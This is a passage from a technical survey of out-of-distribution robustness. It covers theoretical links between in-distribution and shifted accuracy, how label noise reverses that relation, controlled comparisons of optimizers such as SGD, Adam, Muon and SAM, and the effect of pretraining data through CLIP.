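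For classification, the result closest to the survey comes from *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022), which covers linear classifiers trained with a ridge penalty on Gaussian data. In the limit of many dimensions, OOD error is a fixed increasing function of ID error, whatever the loss function, the strength of the penalty, the number of examples or the amount of label noise. None of these training choices can therefore produce effective robustness within this family of models.

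Write $R$ for an error rate, and suppose that the OOD data contain no directions that were absent from training. The relation is then

$$\tan(\pi R_{\text{OOD}}) = \sqrt{h}\,\tan(\pi R_{\text{ID}}),$$

where $h$ measures how much the shift emphasizes features that matter little to the true rule, and so are poorly learned. With $h = 5$, every classifier with 90% ID accuracy has 80% OOD accuracy. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with slope 1 and an offset of $\frac{1}{2}\log h$. LeJeune and colleagues note that this transformation is very close to a probit, though strictly it is the probit of twice the error rate. The Gaussian model above, by contrast, gives a line with a free slope and no offset. The line fitted to CIFAR-10.1 has both a slope different from 1 and an offset, so neither theory reproduces it alone.

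If the OOD data do contain directions that never varied in training, the relation still holds but flattens out, and even a classifier with no ID error makes some OOD errors. Whether the relation survives also depends on how people train and measure the models:

- With an $\ell_1$ penalty instead of a ridge penalty, it survives only for shifts with $h = 1$.
- When the measure of performance is the logistic or hinge loss instead of the error rate, OOD loss is no longer an increasing function of ID loss.

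The main theorem assumes that the training features vary equally in every direction in which they vary at all. The two-feature case violates this assumption, which is why a ridge penalty can change the relation in that case but not under the theorem.

### Label noise can reverse the slope

In all of these theories, a better ID model is usually also a better OOD model. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, describe conditions under which a better ID model is a worse OOD model. The training set needs some wrong labels, the model must fit them all (interpolation), and the data must have many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task.

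The features that carry the true signal cannot explain a wrong label, so a model that fits wrong labels must use nuisance features to memorise them. The weights it puts on these features do little harm on ID data, but they cause errors if the shift changes the nuisance features. A larger training set contains more wrong labels, so the model uses more nuisance features and becomes more fragile even as its ID accuracy rises.

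Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose the classifier gives weight to $k$ nuisance features, with sizes between $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$. The shift adds to each of these features an independent random amount with spread $s$. On average, the shift lowers the score of a positively classified example by at least $a$ times the sum of the weights' sizes. Let $C$ be the largest score that the classifier gives to any example before the shift, and assume $C \leq k\,a\,w_{\min}$. Then the shift flips the classifier's answer on such an example with probability at least

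$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(a\,w_{\min} - C/k)^2}{2 s^2 w_{\max}^2}\right).$$

As an invented example, suppose all the weights are 0.1, with $a = 0.5$, $s = 1$ and $C = 5$. The guaranteed probability is then 46% with 125 nuisance features and 99.8% with 200. The average push from the shift grows in proportion to $k$, while its random part grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$.

The paper tests the idea in simulation and on two image datasets. The simulated data had 300 features, only one of which was useful. With 20% of the labels wrong, a larger training set raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. With clean labels, it raised both. Among networks trained to zero training error on Colored MNIST, ID and OOD accuracy were positively related when few labels were wrong and negatively related when many were.

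The largest experiment used a version of the FMoW satellite image dataset in which the type of building or land is correlated with the region of the world in the training data. Sanyal and colleagues added label noise with probability 0.5 and fine-tuned more than 400 ImageNet-pretrained networks with various widths, learning rates and weight decays.

| Training labels | Training data fitted completely? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
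|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | No | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

The runs that did not fit the noise completely had stopped early, used stronger regularization or used narrower networks. Here, these training choices, which seemed irrelevant in the survey, determine whether OOD accuracy rises or falls with ID accuracy. Noisy labels and the nuisance link between region and label reversed the slope together, but neither did so alone.

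These conditions are severe, with label noise of 0.5 and a planted spurious correlation, and the line is clean and positive on the ordinary FMoW data. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the line can reverse than that it often does. It is most relevant to large datasets scraped from the web, where wrong labels are common and shortcuts are easy to find.

### From linear models to deep networks

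Most of these theories concern linear classifiers on a fixed set of features. The last layer of a deep network is also a linear classifier, but training shapes its input features. Changing the optimizer or the architecture can therefore change the class means, the covariance and the effect of the shift together, whereas the theorems hold these constant while $\theta$ varies. Real shifts are also not random directions, and networks trained on the same pictures may well be vulnerable to the same shifts.

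LeJeune and colleagues saw the effect of different features directly when they trained several networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits on MNIST, an easy dataset, and tested them throughout training on ARDIS, a harder one. Their formula fitted most of the networks well, but each architecture needed its own curve, and ResNet-50 did not fit. Many networks also temporarily lost accuracy on ARDIS when they reached about 90% on MNIST, which the team attributes to changes in the learned features. A theory with fixed features thus explains why one network stays on a curve as its training settings vary, but not why very different networks share a single line on CIFAR-10.2 or ImageNetV2.

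The covariance also appears in more recent work on linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) predicts a probe's OOD performance from the similarity between two probes' directions, weighted by the covariance of the data. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With the covariance of all the data, the relation between similarity and AUROC was almost linear, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The $R^2$ fell to 0.83 with the covariance pooled within the classes, because the predicted relation is then a curve, and to 0.79 for probes that point from one class mean to the other, which ignore the covariance. This theory predicts OOD performance from the direction of a classifier's weights, which ID accuracy does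 not determine. In the two-feature case, two classifiers with identical ID accuracy pointed in perpendicular directions and differed by 21 points under noise.

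## Controlled comparisons of optimizers and hyperparameters

In the Gaussian model, no optimizer can lift a classifier above the line, but in the two-feature case, the choice of optimizer can change OOD accuracy substantially. Training the same network on the same data and changing only the optimizer can test these predictions more directly than surveying models that are already trained.

For two models $f_A$ and $f_B$, the difference in effective robustness is

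$$\rho(f_A) - \rho(f_B) = \left[\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f_A) - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f_B)\right] - \left[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f_A)) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f_B))\right].$$

If the two models have the same ID accuracy, the second bracket is zero, so the comparison needs no trend line and works even on shifts like Camelyon17 that don't have one.

Each optimizer also needs its own tuning, because a good learning rate for SGD can be a hundred times too large for Adam. Differences in tuning have led to contradictory findings even about ID accuracy. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson et al., 2017) found that adaptive optimizers generalize worse than SGD. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi et al., 2019) tuned more of Adam's settings and found that Adam never did worse than SGD with momentum.

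### Variation from the random seed

Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds produce different networks, because the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out ID data but behave differently elsewhere. They found that image classifiers that differed only in their seed had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet but varied much more on some of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. ID validation cannot distinguish such models, so an OOD gap between two single runs with different optimizers may be due only to the seeds.

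Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, measured this variation on PACS, a set of 9,991 pictures in four styles: photos, art, cartoons and sketches. They used art as the OOD test set and trained their networks on the other three styles.

| OOD accuracy of | Seed 2021 | Seed 2022 | Seed 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
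| Momentum SGD | 86.47% | 86.47% | 87.74% | 86.9% |
| Adam | 81.20% | 87.06% | 85.69% | 84.7% |

Adam's three runs span almost six points, and Adam beats the other optimizer with one of the three seeds. The averages differ by 2.2 points with a standard error of about 1.8, so these six runs don't show that either optimizer is better. If the spread in the table is typical, detecting a one-point difference at two standard errors would take about 40 runs per optimizer. Few optimizer studies can repeat a single setting that many times.

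### Five optimizers on ten datasets

The main experiment in the same study, which Naganuma and colleagues revised in 2023, is much larger, with more than 20,000 trained models, ten datasets and five optimizers. Plain SGD, SGD with momentum, and Nesterov momentum (a variant that computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current parameters) are non-adaptive, while RMSProp and Adam are adaptive.

Momentum SGD keeps a running sum $v_t$ of past gradients $g_t$ and moves the parameters $\theta$ by it:

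$$v_t = \gamma v_{t-1} + \eta g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - v_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ the momentum. Adam keeps a running average of the gradients, $\hat{m}_t$, and one of their squares, $\hat{s}_t$, and divides the first by the root of the second:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{s}_t} + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, but it also sets how adaptive Adam is. Suppose one parameter has a typical gradient of 0.01 and another of 0.0001. With the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, both take steps of the same size. With $\epsilon = 10^{-3}$, the first takes steps ten times as large as the second, and with $\epsilon = 1$ about a hundred times as large, as under momentum SGD. Adam with an unrestricted $\epsilon$ thus includes momentum SGD as a special case and can do worse only if it is poorly tuned,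 which explains the result of Choi and colleagues. To keep the comparison meaningful, Naganuma and colleagues limited $\epsilon$ to between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-3}$, a wider range than people use in practice.

Within these limits, they tuned each optimizer by Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to pick the next settings to try. The search maximized ID validation accuracy and ran 200 to 1,160 trials per optimizer on each dataset. Most searches covered learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$, weight decay from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ and momentum from 0 to 0.99999.

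Seven of the ten datasets come from DomainBed, each with one fixed domain as the OOD test set (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had held out every domain in turn). Two more, Amazon and CivilComments, are text datasets from WILDS. In the tenth, the Backgrounds Challenge, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet must sort objects into nine broad classes, such as dog or vehicle, after each object has been pasted onto the background of another image. Training each of these models takes 256 GPU hours, so Naganuma and colleagues compared only momentum SGD and Adam on this dataset. They also repeated Colored MNIST with a ResNet-20 and PACS with a vision transformer (ViT), which makes twelve tasks.

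### Three ways to pick the winner

The table compares the OOD accuracy of momentum SGD and Adam in three ways. The first pair of columns gives the best OOD score from the whole search. The second gives the average OOD accuracy of the ten models with the highest ID validation accuracy. For the third, Naganuma and colleagues grouped models into ten-point bins by ID accuracy and averaged the OOD accuracy of all models in the highest bin.

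| Task | Best OOD: momentum | Best OOD: Adam | Ten best by ID: momentum | Ten best by ID: Adam | Top ID bin: momentum | Top ID bin: Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 95.41 | 96.40 | 93.09 | 95.76 | 87.84 | 94.43 |
| Colored MNIST | 34.23 | 73.92 | 10.04 | 10.08 | 12.86 | 16.12 |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-20 | 33.50 | 31.47 | 11.00 | 10.09 | 19.62 | 21.70 |
| VLCS | 99.43 | 99.29 | 98.15 | 96.76 | 96.81 | 94.49 |
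| PACS | 89.55 | 89.30 | 85.60 | 82.36 | 78.58 | 70.86 |
| PACS, ViT | 91.80 | 91.26 | 90.28 | 90.05 | 87.07 | 85.17 |
| OfficeHome | 65.01 | 63.82 | 62.65 | 60.09 | 60.38 | 57.74 |
| TerraIncognita | 62.41 | 61.35 | 44.67 | 41.82 | 42.22 | 40.76 |
| DomainNet | 61.91 | 58.48 | 55.96 | 55.67 | 57.40 | 56.05 |
| Backgrounds Challenge | 80.09 | 77.90 | 78.99 | 75.55 | 74.98 | 69.14 |
| Amazon | 54.66 | 52.00 | 54.13 | 52.44 | 52.20 | 51.32 |
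| CivilComments | 57.69 | 46.82 | 50.09 | 33.13 | 44.79 | 23.55 |

Naganuma and colleagues report that momentum SGD beats Adam on 11 of the 12 tasks when models are selected by ID validation accuracy, but that count compares the best non-adaptive optimizer with the best adaptive one. Momentum SGD alone beats Adam on 10, because Adam is 0.04 points ahead on Colored MNIST, where both score far below the 50% expected from guessing. They also report 11 for models matched by ID accuracy, but in the highest ID bin the non-adaptive methods win 9 of the 12. The best-OOD comparison gives 10.

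These counts all favour momentum SGD, but they give tiny and large differences equal weight. The best PACS models differ by 0.25 points, or about six pictures if the art domain is of average size. On VLCS the gap is 0.14 points. Gaps in the best-OOD columns exceed 2 points only on DomainNet, the Backgrounds Challenge, Amazon, CivilComments and the two Colored MNIST tasks.

The best-OOD scores measure what an optimizer can reach, which may be higher than what a practitioner without OOD labels would get. Comparing these scores also favors optimizers with more trials, since the maximum of 400 noisy scores tends to be higher than the maximum of 200. But this doesn't explain momentum SGD's wins, because Adam usually had as many trials or more (412 against 200 on PACS, and 567 against 347 on the Backgrounds Challenge).

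The appendix tables contain at least one error. For RMSProp on Amazon, the ten models with the highest OOD accuracy average 48.67% OOD, while the ten picked by ID accuracy average 50.93% OOD. The second average can't be higher than the first, because both sets come from the same search.

### Why Colored MNIST reverses the ranking

In Colored MNIST, each digit is coloured red or green, and the label indicates whether it is below 5, with 15% of the labels flipped. Colour predicts the label correctly 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. A model that predicts from colour alone does well on ID data but scores about 10% on the test domain, while one that reads every digit correctly scores about 85% on both.

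According to Naganuma and colleagues, the non-adaptive optimizers learn the colour, while Adam overfits, reaching 100% accuracy on the training set, flipped labels included. As Adam overfits, its ID validation accuracy stays flat but its OOD accuracy gradually rises. Overfitting is normally harmful, but a network can't memorise individual digits by their colour alone, so here it presumably pushes the network towards other features of the image and away from colour, whose relationship to the label reverses under the shift.

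The 40-point advantage appears only when models are selected by OOD accuracy. When they are selected by ID accuracy, every optimizer scores about 10%. With the ResNet-20, momentum SGD is slightly ahead in two of the three comparisons, so the reversal also depends on the architecture.

RMSProp's best score, 89.30%, is higher than a model could reach by reading the digits perfectly. A model can exceed 85% on the test domain only by associating colours with the opposite labels from those in the training domains, where it would then score far below chance. The best run was therefore probably a failed one that oracle selection picked.

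### Increasing, linear and diminishing returns

Naganuma and colleagues plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy and found three shapes. On DomainNet the points rise in a straight line. On PACS and most of the other DomainBed datasets the curve steepens, so the last few points of ID accuracy bring the largest OOD gains. On CivilComments the curve flattens, and improving the ID accuracy of an already good model barely improves its accuracy on the worst group of comments. Switching both axes to the probit scale did not straighten every curve.

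A straight line is a poor baseline for effective robustness when the trend is curved. The binned comparison avoids this problem, but bins ten points wide match ID accuracy only roughly. On the invented trend line from the worked example (slope 0.9, offset −0.3), a model with 92% ID accuracy has a predicted OOD accuracy of 83.3%, and one with 97% has 91.8%. Both would fall into the top bin. If one optimizer's models cluster near 97% and the other's near 92%, the bin shows a gap of about 8.5 points even though neither optimizer gives any effective robustness. The PACS gap in the top bin is 7.7 points, and PACS shows increasing returns, so differences in ID accuracy matter most at the top of the scale.

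A separate experiment on PACS matches ID accuracy much more closely. Momentum SGD reached 96.79% ID and 87.03% OOD accuracy, while Adam reached 96.78% and 83.94%. This three-point gap is probably the best single piece of evidence in the study that the optimizer affects effective robustness, but it is not conclusive because the three Adam seeds varied considerably. Momentum SGD's lead also shrank to 0.01 points under IRM, 0.15 under CORAL and 0.85 under V-REx (a penalty on differences in loss between domains), partly because momentum SGD did worse with these objectives than with ERM.

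### How far the result reaches

Most of these models are fine-tuned. DistilBERT, the language model used for the two text datasets, comes pretrained. DomainBed's standard ResNet-50 starts from ImageNet weights, and Naganuma and colleagues follow its setup. Only the models for the Backgrounds Challenge and the MNIST tasks are trained from scratch. Of these, the Backgrounds Challenge models are the most comparable to the ImageNet models in the surveys, because only they use real photographs. On the Backgrounds Challenge, the best ID accuracy was the same for both optimizers, and the best OOD accuracy was 2.2 points higher for momentum SGD. The rest of the study mostly bears on whether SGD preserves a pretrained model's robustness better than AdamW, which a later section covers.

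The CivilComments gap, by far the largest outside Colored MNIST, may partly reflect how Naganuma and colleagues tuned Adam. The ordinary ERM baseline in WILDS, trained using AdamW (a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the adaptive step) at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, scored 56.0% on the worst group of comments. That is nine points above the best of Naganuma and colleagues' 554 Adam runs and close to momentum SGD's 57.69%. The lowest learning rate in their search range was also $10^{-5}$. They drew their initial candidates uniformly, and if that was on a linear scale, fewer than 1% would have been below $10^{-4}$.

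The learning-rate schedule also changed the gap. The table gives the best OOD accuracy on the two text datasets for four schedules without warmup (gradually increasing the learning rate at the start of training).

| Schedule | CivilComments: momentum | CivilComments: Adam | Amazon: momentum | Amazon: Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 47.82 | 44.29 | 53.33 | 53.33 |
| Cosine decay | 56.98 | 45.40 | 54.67 | 54.67 |
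| Linear decay (default) | 57.69 | 46.82 | 54.67 | 52.00 |
| Step decay | 47.82 | 44.29 | 52.00 | 53.33 |

Changing the schedule lowered momentum SGD's score on CivilComments by almost ten points, nearly as much as the 10.9 points between the two optimizers in the main comparison. On Amazon, the gap in the main results disappears with cosine decay, where momentum SGD, Adam and AdamW all score 54.67%. The Amazon scores also move in steps of 1.33 points, or 1/75, presumably because the metric is the accuracy for one particular user with 75 test reviews. If so, momentum SGD's lead over Adam under the default schedule amounts to two reviews.

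Other checks support Naganuma and colleagues' findings. Stopping training early did not remove Adam's disadvantage, which is evidence against the explanation that it converges faster and then overfits. Raising $\epsilon$, which makes Adam less adaptive, moved its results towards those of momentum SGD, as expected if adaptivity were the cause.

These results may be compatible with the hyperparameter sweeps by Miller and colleagues, where models stayed on the line, because the two studies share almost no shifts. Naganuma and colleagues did not test CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2 or FMoW, the shifts for which Miller and colleagues state their conjecture. On CIFAR-10-C, which appears in both studies, momentum SGD averaged 42.89% and Adam 42.06%, with standard deviations of almost seven points. The optimizer could therefore make a difference of a few points on some shifts, and more on a subpopulation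 shift like CivilComments, while the broad pattern in the surveys still holds.

The covariance argument doesn't determine which optimizer should do better, because in the two-feature case Adam's first step was better under noise than gradient descent's. Naganuma and colleagues cite Khoury (2019), in which SGD produced networks more robust to adversarial perturbations than adaptive methods did.

### Later comparisons that rank the optimizers differently

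*One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares SGD, Adam, four adaptive relatives of Adam and three optimizers that look for flat regions of the loss, all with plain ERM on domain-generalization data. It also introduces GENIE, an optimizer that balances how much each parameter contributes during training. GENIE beat SGD by 6.36%, Adam by 5.69% and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM, described below) by 4.37%. These margins put SAM ahead of Adam and Adam slightly ahead of SGD, whereas Naganuma and colleagues found SGD ahead of Adam on similar data. Researchers who propose an optimizer have an interest in its margin but less of one in the order of the methods it beats, so the disagreement over SGD and Adam deserves some weight.

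*OptiSelect* (2026) trains small language models with several optimizers and a method that selects training data to suit each optimizer. AdEMAMix, a relative of Adam, had the best average accuracy on five in-domain tasks, including the ARC science questions, but AdamW had the best average on four out-of-domain tasks. This does not show effective robustness, because the comparison does not match the optimizers on in-domain accuracy and an average over four benchmarks is noisy.

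### Muon against Adam and SGD

Muon is a recent optimizer that several developers of large language models now use in place of AdamW. It treats the weights of each layer as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. If $M_t$ is the running average of a layer's gradient matrices, with singular value decomposition $M_t = U_t \Sigma_t V_t^\top$, the update is

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U_t V_t^\top.$$

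The singular values in $\Sigma_t$ measure the gradient's strength along each direction. Muon discards them, so it takes a step of size one along a direction with singular value 10 and also along one with singular value 0.1.

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, compared the three optimizers on corrupted data. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and a small vision transformer (ViT-S) for 300 epochs on ImageNet, and tested both on ImageNet-C. They also trained GPT-2-style language models with 124 and 354 million parameters on web text and tested them on text with artificial typos (inserted, dropped and swapped letters, and letters replaced by a neighbouring key). They searched over learning rates separately for each optimizer and chose the settings with the best clean validation score. All results are averages over three seeds,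 except those of the larger language model. "Adam" means AdamW in the vision experiments.

| Model and measure | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on ImageNet-C | 28.49 ± 0.09 | 31.85 ± 0.13 | 32.17 ± 0.22 |
| ViT-S, accuracy on ImageNet-C | 54.12 ± 0.26 | 49.22 ± 0.09 | 55.84 ± 0.19 |
| GPT-2, perplexity on typos (lower is better) | 39.70 ± 0.23 | – | 37.89 ± 0.16 |
| GPT-2 Medium, perplexity on typos | 33.64 | – | 31.92 |

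Muon has the best average in every row. On the ResNet-18 it leads SGD by only 0.3 points, and SGD does slightly better on blur and on digital corruptions such as compression. The order of SGD and Adam reverses between the two vision networks, which is a problem for any general claim that non-adaptive optimizers are more robust. The earlier optimizer study could hardly have detected this, since its only vision transformer was the one on PACS. The ResNet-18 comparison is probably a little unfair to Adam, because the weight decay was fixed at $10^{-4}$, a standard value for SGD. AdamW multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate, which is normally much smaller than SGD's, so the same value regularizes it far less.

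These results measure relative robustness. Ruan and colleagues matched the architecture, data and training budget across optimizers, but not the clean accuracy. Their robustness table has no clean scores, so one can't compute effective robustness from it, but one can work out how much higher Muon's clean accuracy would have to be to explain its lead. This calculation assumes a trend line with slope 1 on the probit scale, and clean accuracies for Muon of 70% on the ResNet-18 and 80% on the ViT-S, which are typical for these networks.

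| Comparison | Lead on ImageNet-C (points) | Clean lead that would fully explain it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Muon over SGD | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-18, Muon over Adam | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| ViT-S, Muon over Adam | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| ViT-S, Muon over SGD | 6.6 | 5.0 |

A clean accuracy advantage of 0.3 or 1.2 points would be unremarkable for a new optimizer, so the first and third leads could easily be movement along the line. The other two would require a larger gap in clean accuracy, but such a gap is plausible because SGD is known to train transformers poorly and Adam is often weak on convolutional networks.

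The language results point more clearly towards a general improvement. Average loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and for GPT-2, Muon's loss is lower than Adam's by 0.047 on inserted letters, 0.046 on dropped letters, 0.046 on neighbouring keys and 0.048 on swaps. If Muon made the model especially resistant to typos, the gain might be larger for some kinds than for others. A nearly constant gain is what we would see if Muon had a lower loss on all text, including clean text.

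Ruan and colleagues also propose a mechanism based on the margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong one. With a larger margin, a corruption must change the scores more to flip the answer. At the last layer of the ViT-S, Muon's average margin was 3.29, compared with 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD. But multiplying all of a network's scores by 1.05 would raise its margin by 5% without changing any answers, so Muon's 5% lead over Adam is weak evidence for this mechanism. Ruan and colleagues also describe the data behind these margins inconsistently, as corrupted in the main text and as clean in the appendix.

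Their theorem is more careful, because it compares optimizers at the same training loss. In it, a linear classifier must tell apart many classes that fall into groups of $n$, like breeds of dog within "dog". Every input has a feature of strength $a$ that it shares with its group and a feature of strength $b$ that is unique to its class. Let $v$ measure how strongly the learned scores separate groups, and $u$ how strongly they separate classes within a group. Starting from zero weights and with momentum left out, the ratios are

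$$\left(\frac{v}{u}\right)_{\text{Muon}} = \frac{\sqrt{a^2 n + b^2}}{b}, \qquad \left(\frac{v}{u}\right)_{\text{Adam}} = \frac{an + b}{b}.$$

With $a = b$ and groups of 100 classes, the ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam. Adam takes as large a step on the shared feature as on each unique one, and the shared feature helps all 100 classes in the group at once, so groups become easy to separate long before individual classes do. At a given loss, the average margin falls as the ratio rises above 1, so Muon's margin is larger. Ruan and colleagues prove that, with many groups of many classes, Muon's margin exceeds Adam's at every loss level and exceeds plain gradient descent's until the loss becomes extremely small.

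In this case, the optimizer changes the solution, not just the speed of reaching it. However, each class consists of a single fixed input, and there is no shifted test data. We would need experiments on real shifts, with clean accuracies, to tell whether the larger margin produces effective robustness.

### Paths between AdamW and Muon solutions

Researchers have known since 2018 that a simple curve through weight space often connects two separately trained networks, with low loss all along it, a property called mode connectivity. Zhang, Kim and colleagues asked in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) whether this still holds when every model on the path must resemble the output of one particular optimizer.

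Earlier theory can make "resemble" precise. If AdamW converges with weight decay $\lambda$, the largest entry of its weights is at most $1/\lambda$. For Muon, the same limit applies to the operator norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Muon's constraint is stricter at equal $\lambda$, because no entry of a matrix can exceed its operator norm, but the operator norm can be much larger than every entry. For example, a 100-by-100 matrix with 0.1 in every entry has an operator norm of 10.

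Zhang and colleagues proved that in sufficiently wide two-layer networks, the solutions satisfying one optimizer's constraint form a single connected set. Whether the sets for different optimizers connect to each other depends on the data, the width and the weight decay. They constructed a small network in which AdamW and Muon converge to separate sets of zero-loss solutions, and every path between the sets passes through models with higher loss.

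In GPT-2 training, low-loss paths connected AdamW and Muon models, though a straight line between two models' weights did not keep the loss low. AdamW's weight matrices have a few outlying singular values, while the singular values of Muon's are more concentrated. Paths between two models from the same optimizer kept that optimizer's pattern, and paths from AdamW to Muon changed gradually between the two.

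Zhang and colleagues report that models along the mixed paths can generalize better OOD. They measure this with the barrier, the loss of a model on the path minus the weighted average of the losses at the path's two ends. A model can have a negative barrier and still be worse than one of the ends. For example, if the ends have OOD losses of 3.0 and 3.4 and the midpoint has 3.15, the barrier is −0.05, but the first end still has the lowest loss. As with ensembles, a claim of effective robustness would need a comparison at equal ID performance.

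### Flat minima

A popular idea is that a network generalizes better if its loss stays low when its weights change slightly, which makes the minimum "flat" rather than "sharp". SAM builds this into training. Instead of the loss $L(\theta)$, it minimizes the worst loss within a small distance $r$ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \leq r} L(\theta + \delta).$$

Naganuma and colleagues tried SAM on two of their datasets.

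| Dataset | Accuracy | Momentum SGD | Adam | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | ID | 96.79 ± 0.90 | 96.78 ± 0.42 | 97.54 ± 0.07 |
| PACS | OOD | 87.03 ± 0.65 | 83.94 ± 0.88 | 86.65 ± 0.90 |
| Amazon | ID | 72.51 ± 0.06 | 72.02 ± 0.07 | 73.42 ± 0.07 |
| Amazon | OOD | 53.33 ± 0.00 | 52.67 ± 0.77 | 54.00 ± 0.94 |

SAM has the highest ID accuracy on both PACS and Amazon. On PACS, its OOD accuracy is still slightly below momentum SGD's, so if anything it has less effective robustness. On Amazon, it gains 0.9 points ID and 0.7 points OOD over momentum SGD, which is about what movement along a line would give, and the OOD gain is half of one 1.33-point step. SAM does look better than Adam on PACS, but so does momentum SGD, which is not designed to find flat minima.

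The wider evidence on flatness is no more encouraging. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) measured sharpness in networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and in pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet and MNLI. Rescaling a network's weights can often change plain sharpness without changing any predictions, so they used adaptive sharpness, which scales each change to the size of the weight. Sharpness did not track generalization well. It mostly tracked training settings such as the learning rate, which helped generalization in some setups and hurt it in others. In several cases the sharper models had lower OOD error, the opposite of what we would expect if flatness improved generalization.

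## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Changing the optimizer, objective or augmentation has so far produced gains on single shifts that did not carry over to others. In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that training on different data was the one intervention that helped on several natural shifts. Among the high-accuracy models in their testbed, those clearly above the line were mainly ones trained on far more than ImageNet's usual 1.2 million images.

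### Larger training sets in the first surveys

A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness $\rho$ of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2. For several ResNeXt models trained on a billion Instagram pictures, $\rho$ was 1.5. For EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, trained with 300 million pictures from Google's internal JFT collection, it was 1.1, since the network lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 where the line predicts a loss of 8.6. These gains are small compared with the scatter of standard models around the line. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, extra data raised $\rho$ to as much as 29.1.

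The size of the training set does not explain which models gained. A ResNet-101 trained on the same JFT collection had a $\rho$ of −0.23. The ResNet-152 with the largest gain was trained on the full ImageNet, which has about 14 million images, at most a seventieth as many as the Instagram models were trained on.

Taori and colleagues also tested dataset size directly. They cut the number of ImageNet training images by factors of 2 to 32. Separately, they trained on 500, 250 or 125 of the classes and tested on the 125 that all these models shared. Accuracy fell in both experiments, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. They note that randomly shrinking a dataset may not show what enlarging it would do, and that size might begin to matter only once accuracy on the original distribution is nearly saturated.

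Miller and colleagues compared fine-tuning ImageNet-pretrained networks with training from scratch. On CIFAR-10 and the FMoW satellite pictures, the pretrained networks had higher accuracy on each task's two test sets but stayed on the ordinary line, whereas pretrained networks on iWildCam did not. The researchers suspect that pretraining on ImageNet photographs, which show objects from many angles, makes a network ignore viewpoint, and that this helps with a new camera trap but not with satellite pictures, which are all taken from overhead.

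They also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning. The ten CIFAR-10 classes correspond to ImageNet classes, so this only required enlarging the images and restricting predictions to the relevant classes. On a plot of CIFAR-10.2 accuracy against CIFAR-10 accuracy, these zero-shot models fell on a different line from the usual one, closer to equal accuracy on the two test sets. Presumably, part of the difference arises because networks that never trained on CIFAR-10 can't have learned its quirks. The zero-shot models were still less accurate on CIFAR-10.2, so it must also be somewhat harder for them.

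### CLIP

In 2021, a much larger departure from the line appeared. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with the text that accompanied them on the internet. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the list for picture $i$ and the list for text $j$. Training minimizes a contrastive loss,

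$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/t}},$$

together with the same expression with pictures and texts exchanged ($t$ is a scaling constant). The loss is low when each picture is more similar to its own text than to the others in the batch.

CLIP can classify pictures without labelled examples. It compares each picture with one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a payphone", and picks the class whose sentence is most similar.

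Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven natural shifts, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes). Every zero-shot CLIP model had much more effective robustness than the ImageNet models, and the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift shrank by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, where most ImageNet models lose about 12 points, CLIP lost about 6.

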